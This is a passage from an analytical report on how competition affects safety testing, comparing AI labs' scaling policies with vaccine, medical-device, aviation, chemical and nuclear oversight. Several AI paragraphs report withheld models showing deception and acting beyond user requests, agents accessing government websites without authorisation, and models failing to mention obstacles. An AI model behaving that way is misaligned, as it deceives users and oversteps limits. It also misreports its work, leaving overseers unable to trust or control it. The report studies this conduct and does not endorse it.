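| Anthropic clearly has a significant lead | Delay until it can strongly argue that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has the lead |
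| All competitors with such models clearly have strong safety measures | Delay until its own measures are at least as good |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| The race is close and at least one competitor has weak safety measures | No promise to delay |

The last row isn't in the policy but follows from the other three, and it describes the situation in which a release race is most dangerous. The policy resembles the leader's behaviour in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where the leader could take full precautions only with a big lead.

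Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many close observers thought the company had broken its commitments. That criticism is fair regarding the pause, but the revision also added some duties. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If a decision to proceed depends heavily on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous, the board and a separate trust must approve the report. Outsiders must review the report in some cases, and they can't be teams whose success depends entirely on work from Anthropic and similar companies. This rule addresses Chan's complaint about goodwill, though only for reviewers of the report. Anthropic has since revised the policy four more times, and the July version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4 (2026), still has an appendix on competitors.

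Neither text proves that a lab has tested any model less. But both companies wrote that rivals' actions could change how careful they are, and this admission is fairly credible because it is unflattering. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) reached a similar conclusion after comparing public documents about Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. The study adds little, because it didn't measure testing time and all four firms faced strong competition.

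How much a framework restrains a lab also depends on who interprets it. In February 2026, safety experts claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required, and OpenAI disputed this, according to Fortune (2026). Both sides can cite the framework's text. It requires protection against misaligned models for large-scale internal use, but it describes the danger in terms of models that can also act for long periods without direction.

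### Two models that labs held back

Two decisions in 2026 went against what a simple theory of racing predicts.

The first came in April, when Anthropic voluntarily restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, which could use its hacking ability to secure their own software. Epoch AI, a research group, later judged that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but was less sure that it was much better at finding them. Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale in June, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

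In September, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at completing tasks, and the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Jain also described high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the user's request without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

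These accounts come from OpenAI, which didn't release the evidence behind them. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but wanted independent oversight of how the company made it. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's compared releasing the model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He also noted that the published information didn't show how likely this model was to cause harm.

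Even so, unlike McDonnell Douglas and Boeing, OpenAI had somebody with the power to stop a release who acted on a bad test result.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. In its announcement, the company said the new model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. But in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file. The delay therefore seems to have prevented most, but not all, of the decline. A published comparison with the withheld model would show how much OpenAI had fixed.

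### What explains the decisions

The market discipline argument applies fairly well to GPT-6.1. A business that gives an AI agent access to its files and accounts will suffer directly if the agent exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. Customers might not have noticed this behavior before buying, but many would have found out quickly. OpenAI therefore had a reason to wait even if it cared only about sales.

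This explanation works less well for Mythos Preview, because the main danger was to other people. Many customers would have been willing to buy a model that was unusually good at hacking. The restriction may have improved Anthropic's reputation, but it also lost the company sales. A lead of several months would have reduced that loss, since no rival could immediately offer those customers an equivalent model.

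Recent incidents probably had more influence on OpenAI. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run after the Hugging Face breach in July and began preparing a new safety framework. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company's new monitoring used about 20% extra computing power. That is a substantial increase in a race where computing power is scarce.

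OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives the breach as one of two reasons for concern. The other was early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability, which OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed two weeks later. The 2025 framework required the company to halt development at that level until it had specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI also said in the framework that it expected to update it first. So the company was following its plan, but it was working out the standard when it already had a valuable product that would have to meet it.

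In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation. It paused training of its most advanced models the week before it withheld GPT-6.1. GPT-6.1 had the same kind of faults, so the incidents are a likely cause of the decision to withhold it. They can't have caused the restriction on Mythos Preview, which came three months before the Hugging Face breach.

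Political pressure is harder to assess. OpenAI confirmed the delay on 28 September, a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump at the White House. But The Wall Street Journal had already reported the delay, so the company may not have chosen the date. The pressure also went in both directions. Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for a slower pace that month (The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026)), while Trump wrote "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" and said he wouldn't slow AI down.

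Investors could also push labs toward either faster releases or more caution. According to *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of trillions of dollars, and had to keep offering better models to justify those valuations. But a scandal just before the share sales would have been expensive.

The most plausible explanation is that the summer's incidents made OpenAI stricter, and that it also had commercial and political reasons to be. Anthropic's own judgement of the danger and its technical lead over rivals seem to have mattered more in the case of Mythos Preview. If these explanations are right, neither case shows that a lab would hold back a release when it has had no recent scandal and a rival is close behind.

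AI labs may soon have to decide whether to hold back models over safety concerns. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) describes unreleased models that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI don't think the companies can safely release. It draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, some of whom feared that executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI said it had adopted requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

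Labs are more likely to publicise a delayed release than a test they dropped, so the known cases show that labs sometimes wait, but not how often.

### Early releases and likes on Hugging Face

The one large statistical study of release timing in AI, *Racing to Release*, measures popularity rather than safety testing. It covers 66,935 models that developers adapted from popular open models from 2024 and shared on Hugging Face within a year of the original model's release.

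Quality was measured by the number of likes from other users. After adjusting for downloads of both the adaptation and its base model, an adaptation released 100 days later got an estimated 10% or so fewer likes. When twice as many adaptations of the same base model came out in a week, each got roughly 4% to 5% fewer likes. Later release was associated with fewer likes in 11 of the 12 monthly groups, and more crowded release weeks were in 10.

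Part of the timing result may come from how the researchers counted likes. They recorded each model's total on 3 February 2026, so older models had more time to collect likes. For a base model from December 2024, an adaptation released immediately had about 14 months, while one released a year later had about two. Adjusting for downloads helps, because downloads also build up over time, but it may not remove the whole effect.

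The study offers some evidence that releasing first is rewarded, since early models seem to get more attention, but it offers no evidence on safety. Users can like a model because it is fast, funny or willing to answer anything, and a developer might gain likes by removing its safeguards. The researchers caution that likes are no substitute for safety evaluations.

The result also differs from Hill and Stein's theory that more time produces better work. Developers on Hugging Face who took more time got fewer likes, which suggests that likes may not measure careful work. The study didn't record how long developers spent on testing, and most people who adapt an open model have far less at stake than a frontier AI lab.

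### Records that would settle the question

The labs could largely settle whether testing has fallen by publishing a dated log for each model, showing when each group of testers got access, which version they had, when they finished, and when the lab decided to release. The log would also need the hours of expert work and the amount of computing power used, so that readers could tell whether shorter testing came from automation or neglect. In its framework, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results and its reasons for release, but not how long the tests took.

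A list of the tests a lab planned but dropped would be even more useful, as would the date on which testers found each serious problem. Losing the third week of testing would matter little if testers found nearly all the serious problems in the first week, but a testing period of a few days would be hard to defend if important problems kept appearing in the second month, as they reportedly did with GPT-4.

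To find out whether competition shortens testing, researchers would need to compare the testing a lab had scheduled before a rival's announcement with the testing it did afterwards. They would also need to know how much schedules changed when no rival had announced anything. If labs regularly cut tests in the days after a rival's announcement but not at other times, that would be good evidence that competition was the cause.

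## Approval before sale

A firm that tests its product for an extra month normally gives its rivals a month's head start. Under approval before sale, no firm may sell a product until a public authority has judged the evidence of its safety, so skipping a required test saves no time. In the earlier example of two firms sharing a market worth 100, the rule would raise each firm's payoff from 35 to 50.

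Requiring approval before sale works only if the rule covers every serious rival and the authority can tell whether a firm tested properly. Even then, a firm in a race will tend to stop testing once it has done enough to pass. Some of the pressure to move quickly also shifts to the authority, as it did when Congress gave the FDA deadlines for reviewing drugs.

### Evidence or waiting

An authority can require a certain standard of evidence before a firm sells a product, or it can make every firm wait a fixed time. Under either rule, a firm can't sell sooner by cutting tests, but the two rules give firms different incentives.

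In the earlier worked example, a firm with four rivals tested for 2.5 months and missed 29% of the dangerous defects. If an authority required firms to catch 90% of them before release, the same testers would need 4.6 months. A firm that doubled its testing speed by hiring more people could finish in 2.3 months, so the race gives it a reason to hire them. If the authority instead made every firm wait 4.6 months, extra testers would save no time. A firm could do no testing during the wait and then release its product with every defect still in place.

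Waiting still makes sense when harm takes time to appear. If a side effect starts five weeks after an injection, a three-week trial will miss it however many volunteers take part. A good standard of evidence may therefore include a waiting period based on how long the harm should take to appear.

### What Operation Warp Speed ran in parallel

Covid-19 vaccines are the best case for studying these rules, because several companies raced to make one and the regulator had to decide in public how much evidence to demand. The first US trials had begun by the end of March 2020, and Americans outside the trials got their first shots on 14 December, which was the fastest anyone had developed a vaccine up to then.

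Companies usually develop vaccines one step at a time, partly to save money. They don't want to pay for a trial with thousands of volunteers until a small one has gone well, or to manufacture millions of doses of a vaccine that may fail. Operation Warp Speed, a US government programme that supported six vaccines, took on some of this financial risk. The government had committed about $13 billion to vaccines by the end of 2020.

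GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by Congress's audit agency, describes how the companies saved time.

| Step | Usual practice | Covid-19 vaccines |
|---|---|---|
| Animal studies | Before human trials | At least half the companies started human trials before finishing some of them |
| Small human trial | Before the large trial | All six companies got early safety results from one before starting a large trial |
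| Reviewing mid-stage trial data | Six months, at one company | Three weeks, at the same company |
| Large-scale manufacturing | Mostly after the trials | Five of the six companies had started by January 2021, while trials were still running |
| Safety follow-up | At least six months for a full licence | A median of two months for emergency use |

Most of these changes risked money rather than patients' safety. If a vaccine failed its large trial, the doses had to be thrown away, but nobody outside the trial had received them.

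The companies did give up some caution, though. One decided it didn't need new animal safety studies because it had done more than ten on vaccines made with the same technology. Another didn't take the time to find the lowest effective dose, accepting that people might get more than they needed. It is also hard to know what the company that reviewed its data in three weeks would have found in six months. GAO got much of its information from the companies, which had an interest in appearing thorough.

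### Two months of follow-up

On 6 October 2020, the FDA published guidance on the evidence it wanted before authorising a Covid-19 vaccine for emergency use. Companies had to follow at least half of the volunteers in their large trials for at least two months after the last dose. The trials also had to include at least five cases of severe Covid-19 among volunteers who got a placebo, according to GBH's *FDA Releases Long-Awaited COVID-19 Vaccine Guidance* (2020). The agency wanted safety data on more than 3,000 vaccine recipients.

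The numbers of cases and people are standards of evidence, which a company could meet sooner by recruiting more volunteers or running its trial where the virus was spreading fast. The two months are a waiting period, whose length the FDA chose for a medical reason. Krause and Gruber (2020), in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*, explained that side effects with a plausible link to a vaccine generally start within six weeks, so two months would give them time to appear and doctors time to assess them. Protection from the body's earliest antibodies might also start to fade in the second month, so a shorter trial could make a vaccine look more useful than it was.

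Krause and Gruber, who both worked in the FDA's vaccine office, accepted that there were arguments for waiting longer, since some of the vaccines used technology that no licensed vaccine had used. The World Health Organization had proposed three months of data on effectiveness. In slides on its standards, the FDA listed what longer follow-up would add, including evidence on whether fading immunity could make a later infection worse. This did not happen with the vaccines the FDA authorised, but two months of follow-up could not have ruled it out.

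The strongest pressure for a shortcut came from the White House, which held up the FDA's guidance on emergency use authorization for COVID-19 vaccines for weeks. President Trump complained that the rules would make it harder to get a vaccine approved before the election on 3 November. The FDA disclosed some of its advice in briefing documents for an advisory committee and issued the full guidance hours later, according to RAPS's *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House* (2020). Requiring approval before sale can protect a careful firm from its rivals, but it also gives politicians a single agency to pressure.

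Pharmaceutical Executive's *Industry Backs Clear FDA Standards for COVID Vaccine Authorization* (2020) reported that the drug industry supported the FDA. This fits the prediction that racing firms can benefit from a rule that binds them all. The companies also needed people to trust their vaccines enough to take them.

The two-month rule seems to have caused little delay. Pfizer announced its first results on 9 November and applied for authorisation on 20 November, once it had enough follow-up data. The delay was 11 days, although Pfizer might have looked at its data earlier without the rule.

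Six months of follow-up would have taken about four months longer. The US death toll from Covid-19 rose from roughly 300,000 on the day of the first shots to about 449,000 on 5 February 2021. Doses were too scarce for an earlier start to have prevented most of those deaths, but the figures show how deadly several more months of waiting could have been.

### A promise by nine companies

A month before the FDA published its guidance, nine chief executives promised to seek approval or emergency authorisation only after a large trial had shown their vaccine to be safe and effective. The signatories listed in Pfizer's *COVID-19 Vaccine Maker Pledge* include every company behind the six Warp Speed vaccines, as well as Merck. By promising together, the companies reduced the risk of losing the race to a less careful rival, at least in the United States.

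The pledge had no penalty for breaking it. It also didn't commit the companies to publishing their data or rule out an emergency application based on early results from a large trial. The developers of Russia's Sputnik V and China's Sinovac vaccine hadn't signed.

It is hard to tell whether the pledge changed what any company did, because the FDA could have rejected a premature application anyway. The pledge would have mattered most if the White House had forced the FDA to lower its standard, because the government would then have needed a company willing to apply under that lower standard, and all the leading companies had publicly promised not to.

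### What later monitoring found

The large trials found that the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines were both about 95% effective. Monitoring then revealed dangers too rare for the trials to detect reliably. By January 2021, US authorities had recorded 11.1 cases of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, per million doses of Pfizer's vaccine and 2.5 per million doses of Moderna's.

At the rate for Pfizer's vaccine, a trial that gave 20,000 people two doses each would have had a 36% chance of including at least one case. The real chance was probably lower, because the trials excluded people who had reacted badly to vaccines before. Waiting longer wouldn't have helped, since over 70% of cases started within 15 minutes of the injection.

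Two other problems emerged later in 2021. Both of these vaccines sometimes caused myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, especially in young men. Among boys of 16 and 17, there was about one case per 10,000 second doses of Pfizer's vaccine. A trial would have needed about 23,000 vaccinated boys of that age to have a 90% chance of finding even one case. Johnson & Johnson's vaccine caused rare blood clots. US authorities paused its use for ten days in April 2021, after six cases in nearly seven million doses, and the FDA restricted it the following year.

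These reactions usually began within days or a few weeks, so following the same volunteers for six months would have done little to reveal them. More volunteers would have helped find myocarditis, but realistically only monitoring after release could have found the clots. This is good evidence for a standard based on what a trial can detect, combined with continued monitoring, and against adding months of waiting for their own sake. The argument applies to harms that appear quickly and would be much weaker for a product that causes cancer after ten years.

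### Russia's early registration

Russia registered Sputnik V on 11 August 2020, after a small early trial and before anyone had published its results. The Pulitzer Center reported that a trial of more than 2,000 people was due to start the next day. *Russia’s Fast-Track Coronavirus Vaccine Draws Outrage over Safety* (Callaway, 2020) reports that Florian Krammer, an immunologist in New York, objected that nobody knew whether the vaccine was safe or effective.

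The reward was partly the prestige of being first, but Russia may not have been first. China had already registered a vaccine, according to Vlassov (2021) in *Sputnik V and Russia’s covid-19 vaccine race*. Registration also brought ordinary Russians little extra protection. Tens of thousands of officials and health workers got early doses, but mass vaccination didn't begin in Moscow until 5 December, nine days before the first shots in the United States.

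Sputnik V then did well in its large trial. In December, The Moscow Times (2020) reported a claimed effectiveness of around 92%, based on 39 infections, eight among vaccinated volunteers and 31 among those who got a placebo. Roughly three times as many volunteers had received the vaccine as the placebo, so about 93 vaccinated volunteers would have caught Covid-19 if the vaccine had no effect. A later analysis of almost 20,000 volunteers put effectiveness at 91.6%, according to The BMJ.

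That doesn't make the early registration a good decision. CureVac, a German company, also had promising early results, but its large trial found that its vaccine was only 48% effective. A government that registered vaccines after small trials would sometimes give millions of people a weak vaccine, and they might take fewer precautions because they thought they were protected.

The secrecy around Sputnik V also made its results harder to trust. Cordell (2020) reported that 37 scientists had questioned apparent duplications in the early data, and that the Russian researchers hadn't shared the underlying figures. Doctors in Moscow told The Moscow Times that they were highly sceptical about taking the vaccine themselves.

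### The AstraZeneca error

AstraZeneca signed the pledge and ran large trials, but it still made the half-dose error mentioned earlier. In November 2020, it reported that the vaccine was 62% effective in people who got two full doses and 90% effective in those who got a half dose first. Nobody in the half-dose group was over 55, so the difference could have come from age, the time between doses or chance. AstraZeneca combined the groups and announced an average of 70%, which didn't describe the vaccine's effectiveness under either dosing regimen.

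Requiring approval didn't prevent this mistake, but it meant that someone outside the company had to evaluate the results. The British regulator authorised two full doses, even though the half dose had produced a better result. The United States never authorised the vaccine.

The vaccine race shows that companies can meet a demanding standard of evidence very quickly when governments are willing to pay for it. We can't tell from the race how much less the companies would have tested without that standard, because Russia and the United States differed in many other ways and there were only a few vaccines to compare. Fear of lawsuits probably explains little of the American companies' care, because US law protected them from most claims over Covid-19 vaccines. But they had reputations to protect, and a bad vaccine could have hurt sales of their other products.

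### Two routes for medical devices

US medical devices seem to allow a more systematic comparison, because one regulator applies two standards of evidence. *Recalls, Innovation, and Competitor Response* (Ball, Macher and Stern, 2019) describes the two routes to market. New and complex devices, such as an implant made from an untried material, go through premarket approval, which normally requires clinical trials. A device similar to one already on the market can get a "510(k) clearance" if the company shows that the two are substantially equivalent.

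Studies of recalls give conflicting impressions of which route is safer. In *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process*, Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011) examined 113 recalls between 2005 and 2009 that involved a risk of serious injury or death. Cleared devices accounted for 80 of them and approved devices for 21. The FDA clears far more devices than it approves, so these counts alone don't show that clearance is less safe.

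Dubin and colleagues (2021) found in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* that companies recalled 27.1% of the 310 approved devices and 10.7% of the 28,246 cleared devices that reached the market between 2008 and 2017. By this measure, the approved devices look more dangerous, even though they had passed the harder test.

Neither result shows whether the harder test works, because the FDA requires it for devices that are more likely to cause serious harm. The same manufacturing fault may cause a minor recall in a hearing aid and a severe one in a heart valve. Companies also initiated all the recalls in Ball and colleagues' data, so the figures partly reflect how willing companies were to act. A better study would compare injury rates for types of device that the FDA moved from one route to the other with rates for similar types it didn't move.

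The routes also affect who can compete. A 2010 estimate published by the device industry's trade association put the cost of bringing a device to market at $31 million to $94 million. A small company that can raise $40 million might be able to copy an existing device but not develop a new one. Requiring clinical trials for every device would probably leave fewer firms in the market, and some patients would wait longer for a device that could help them.

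Ball and colleagues also found that companies brought out new devices sooner through both routes after a competitor's recall. Guidant recalled several of its implantable defibrillators in 2005 and didn't submit a new one for six years, while Medtronic and St. Jude Medical each submitted new models in quick succession. A recall can start a race to win the recalled product's customers. The study didn't measure whether the companies tested less during these races, but a regulator has good reason to insist on its usual evidence during them.

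### When the maker certifies its own aircraft

An authority that covers every competitor can still fail if it relies too heavily on the firms it regulates. Boeing could not sell the 737 MAX without the FAA's approval, but Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf. In some cases, these employees knew about safety concerns but didn't tell the FAA, according to Business Jet Traveler's report on the House investigation into the crashes.

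FAA managers also sometimes sided with Boeing against their own technical experts, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). Economists call it regulatory capture when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to oversee. Hiring more experts wouldn't have solved this problem, because managers had overruled experts who had reached the right conclusion.

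In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law bars the FAA from letting a manufacturer certify a critical design feature until the agency has checked the assumptions about how people will behave, according to House Transportation Committee Democrats' *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act Summary* (2020). Boeing had assumed, for example, that pilots would respond to a false MCAS activation within four seconds. Since 2022, the FAA has also had to approve each new employee whom a manufacturer chooses to act on the agency's behalf.

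The law made it illegal to put undue pressure on these employees, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* explains. The law also repealed a broader power of self-certification that Congress had created in 2003 but the FAA had never put into practice. But manufacturers' employees still do some of the FAA's work, and the manufacturers still pay them. In 2024, an expert panel found that Boeing had made it harder for managers to interfere with these employees, but that retaliation was still possible through decisions about pay and layoffs.

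### Boeing's delays after the reform

The FAA certified the MAX 7, the smallest version of the Boeing 737 MAX, in August 2026, after almost a decade of review. The FAA (2026) says it reviewed or carried out much of the safety-critical work itself. It also required changes to the flight-control software, the cockpit alerts and the engine anti-ice system, which could overheat and weaken the structure around it.

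Larger MAX models with the same anti-ice system were already in service. In 2023, the FAA told their pilots to limit how long they used the system in dry air while Boeing worked on a permanent solution. Acting before sale has a major advantage. The FAA could withhold approval from the MAX 7 until Boeing had a better design, but to put the same pressure on Boeing over the planes in service, it would have had to ground them.

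The FAA approved the largest version, the MAX 10, in October 2026. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, describes it as the first airliner certified under the full requirements of the 2020 law. Boeing made nearly 1,000 test flights, totaling more than 2,000 hours. In July, Boeing's *737-10 completes final certification flight* (2026) reported that flight testing was 100% complete but the safety assessments only 32%. By mid-September, Boeing had about three documents left to submit. Most of the assessment work may already have been done in July and needed only a final check, but the FAA had little time to examine the last assessments.

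The new law is only one reason for the delays. Vasile (2026), in *737 MAX 10 Certification Coming ‘Very Soon,’ Boeing CEO Says*, mainly blames supply problems, the aftermath of the crashes and the anti-ice system. The larger 777X is also late, partly because a faulty engine seal needs more testing than Boeing had planned. In September, Boeing still expected to deliver the first 777X in 2027, but by November its certification was heading for another delay, according to Aviation Week's *Where Is The Boeing 777X?*.

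Delay has been expensive for Boeing. By the time the FAA approved the MAX 10, customers had ordered 1,555 of them, over 30% of all outstanding MAX orders. Airbus overtook Boeing in deliveries after the crashes, according to Semafor's *Boeing earns FAA certification for 737 Max 7*. The crashes and the long grounding must explain much of this, however.

A manufacturer as important as Boeing can also get the rules changed. The 2020 law would have stopped the FAA from certifying planes without a modern cockpit alert system after December 2022. Boeing was going to miss the deadline with both the MAX 7 and the MAX 10, and its chief executive said the company might cancel the MAX 10. Congress removed the deadline but required safety improvements across the MAX fleet, from October 2027 for newly built planes and by October 2029 for existing ones. This may well have been a sensible compromise, but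 a small manufacturer probably couldn't have obtained it.

### Approving individual planes

Besides certifying a design, the FAA or someone acting for it must approve each plane that leaves the factory. The FAA took this power away from Boeing for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025, it began letting Boeing approve planes every other week, and approved them itself in the weeks between. Production quality was comparable in both sets of weeks, and the FAA gave Boeing back the full power in July 2026, according to *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes* (Shepardson, 2026).

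Alternating weeks between the FAA and Boeing was a good way to test delegation, because the same factories built the planes in both sets of weeks. But Boeing knew that the FAA was watching and would restore Boeing's power if it did well. Boeing's staff may be less careful now that the trial is over.

Keeping approval power inside the government didn't guarantee safety either. In January 2024, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight. Boeing had delivered the plane a few months earlier, when only the FAA could approve a new MAX. Investigators found that workers had left out the four bolts meant to hold the panel in place. Cabin trim hid that part of the fuselage, so an inspector of the finished plane could easily have missed the fault. Someone needed to check the work or its records before the trim went on. The FAA responded by capping MAX production at 38 planes a month, which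 limited how much Boeing could gain by hurrying. It raised the cap to 42 in 2025 and supported an increase to 47 in May 2026.

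## Shared standards, peer inspection and independent auditors

A government may not have the experts or the legal power to approve every product before sale. Firms can instead agree on a safety standard and let outsiders, such as a rival's engineers or a hired auditor, check that they follow it. The nine vaccine makers agreed on a standard when they signed their pledge, but nobody checked that they followed it, and there was no penalty for breaking it.

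In the earlier example of two firms sharing a market worth 100, a firm gains 15 by secretly breaking a testing agreement that its rival keeps. If checkers caught every breach, a penalty of 20 would deter the firm. If they caught half, the penalty would have to exceed 30. If they caught one in ten, it would have to exceed 150, which is more than the whole market is worth.

A shared standard therefore needs someone who will notice a breach and someone who can penalize it. Four well-known arrangements differ on both points.

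| Arrangement | Who checks | Who can punish a breach | How anyone has measured the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care (US chemical companies) | The companies themselves, then third-party auditors from 2005 | The trade association, by expelling a member | Members' plants against non-members' |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (US nuclear plants) | Its own staff and experts from other nuclear companies | Other chief executives, the insurer and the government regulator | Before and after, with no comparison group |
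| Commercial Aviation Safety Team (US airlines) | Airlines and the FAA, using shared data | The FAA | Before and after, with no comparison group |
| Pollution audits in Gujarat, India | Third-party auditors | The state's pollution regulator | A randomised experiment |

### A code without outside checks

In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and polls found that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In 1989, the industry's main US trade association responded with Responsible Care, a code that all its members had to adopt.

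The code contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for emissions, as King and Lenox explain in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). For example, it asked companies to keep reducing waste, which they could do by redesigning a plant or using less paper in the office. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that ignored the code, but never did.

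King and Lenox evaluated the code using the toxic emissions that companies had to report to the government for 3,606 chemical plants between 1987 and 1996. They gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies that joined were dirtier than similar companies that didn't, and they then improved more slowly.

Members' slower improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, but that comparison depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The study is good evidence that the code didn't speed up members' improvement and weak evidence that it slowed that improvement. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so anyone who looked only at the trend could easily have concluded that the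 code was working.

Companies choose whether to join, which makes it difficult to compare members with non-members. A company might join because it is struggling to reduce its pollution, and the code would then look worse than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this using instrumental variables, as Hill and Stein did with human proteins. One set of instruments described a company's other plants. If local officials put pressure on Dow Chemical over a plant in New Jersey, Dow has more reason to join Responsible Care, but the pressure shouldn't directly affect a Dow plant in Louisiana. If pollution then changes in Louisiana, membership is a likely cause.

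"Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution? Responsible Care in the Chemical Industry" estimates, using data on 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, that a firm's membership in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, raised its plants' toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution across all the plants was falling by 4% a year, so the increase offset almost four years of that decline.

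The size of this effect is uncertain. In an earlier draft, which covered 2,735 plants, the average effect on pollution per employee was not statistically significant, and only some analyses showed an increase, of 7% to 9%. The method would also fail if Dow developed a cleaner process for New Jersey and then used it in Louisiana. But neither version of the paper found that members cleaned up faster.

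King and Lenox suggest that a code could make things worse by making a careless company look like a careful one. Campaigners and regulators may then leave the company alone, giving it less reason to spend money on reducing its emissions.

The code seems to have done better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, or 69% of those that would otherwise have happened. When they matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the estimated reduction was only 0.66 accidents, or about 15% if the starting rate was the same.

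A likely reason for the difference between pollution and accidents is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, whereas the neighbours breathe most of the pollution. A company therefore has good reason to follow advice on preventing explosions even if nobody checks.

### What certification added

The association tightened the programme in 2005 by making every member hold a certificate from a third-party auditor. Members had to complete their first audits by the end of 2007 and renew the certificate every three years.

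An outside auditor's certificate showed that a company had a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress, according to an early draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013). The auditors did not check emissions, so a company could have an excellent system and still pollute more than its competitors.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined accidents at 1,136 plants and also found no significant effect. Serious accidents are rare, so the second study could have missed a modest improvement.

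Certification may also have come too late to make much difference. Laws and regulations covered 13% of the activities in the original code in 1988 and 75% by 2002. Non-members had to obey the same laws, so the code added less to what was already required.

### Peer inspection of nuclear plants

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the US nuclear industry to set and police its own standards, in addition to any government standards. That December, the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined.

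Reactor owners accepted inspection because an accident at one plant could turn the public against nuclear power and directly cost all of them money. Under the Price-Anderson Act, all reactor owners have to contribute if the damage from an accident exceeds the responsible company's insurance. Devanney, a nuclear power blogger with a low opinion of the government regulator, argues that this made the owners one another's insurers.

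Chemical companies also shared a reputation, but there were many more of them. Suppose a disaster costs an industry $1 billion in lost business, spread evenly across its companies. Each of 26 nuclear companies would lose about $38 million, while each of 1,500 chemical companies would lose less than $1 million. A nuclear company therefore has much more reason to care how others in its industry run their plants, and to pay for inspections.

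*Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011) gives the most detailed public description of the inspections, which the commission studied while looking for a model for the oil industry. About 20 people inspected each site every two years. A third were permanent INPO inspectors, a third were on loan from nuclear companies for 18 to 24 months, and a third came from other companies just for that inspection. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks at the site, and one or two more weeks writing up and reviewing their findings.

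INPO then graded the plant from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, its president met the chief executives in a private room and showed them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, but INPO hadn't given a 5 since the late 1980s. At the conference dinner, INPO publicly congratulated only the plants with a 1.

Plants with poor grades also pay more for insurance, because the companies' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, sees the ratings and charges better plants lower premiums. It insures only owners that belong to INPO or can show equivalent oversight, and by 2011 no owner had tried to qualify without belonging to INPO. INPO can suspend a member that refuses to fix a serious problem. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) says that INPO had never needed to do this, but that a suspended company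 would have trouble getting insurance.

Besides the insurer, plant owners answer to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects their plants and can fine them, as GAO explained in 1991. INPO keeps its grades private, but it tells the NRC about serious problems at particular plants. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice shared its assessment of a plant with the NRC, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of these cases.

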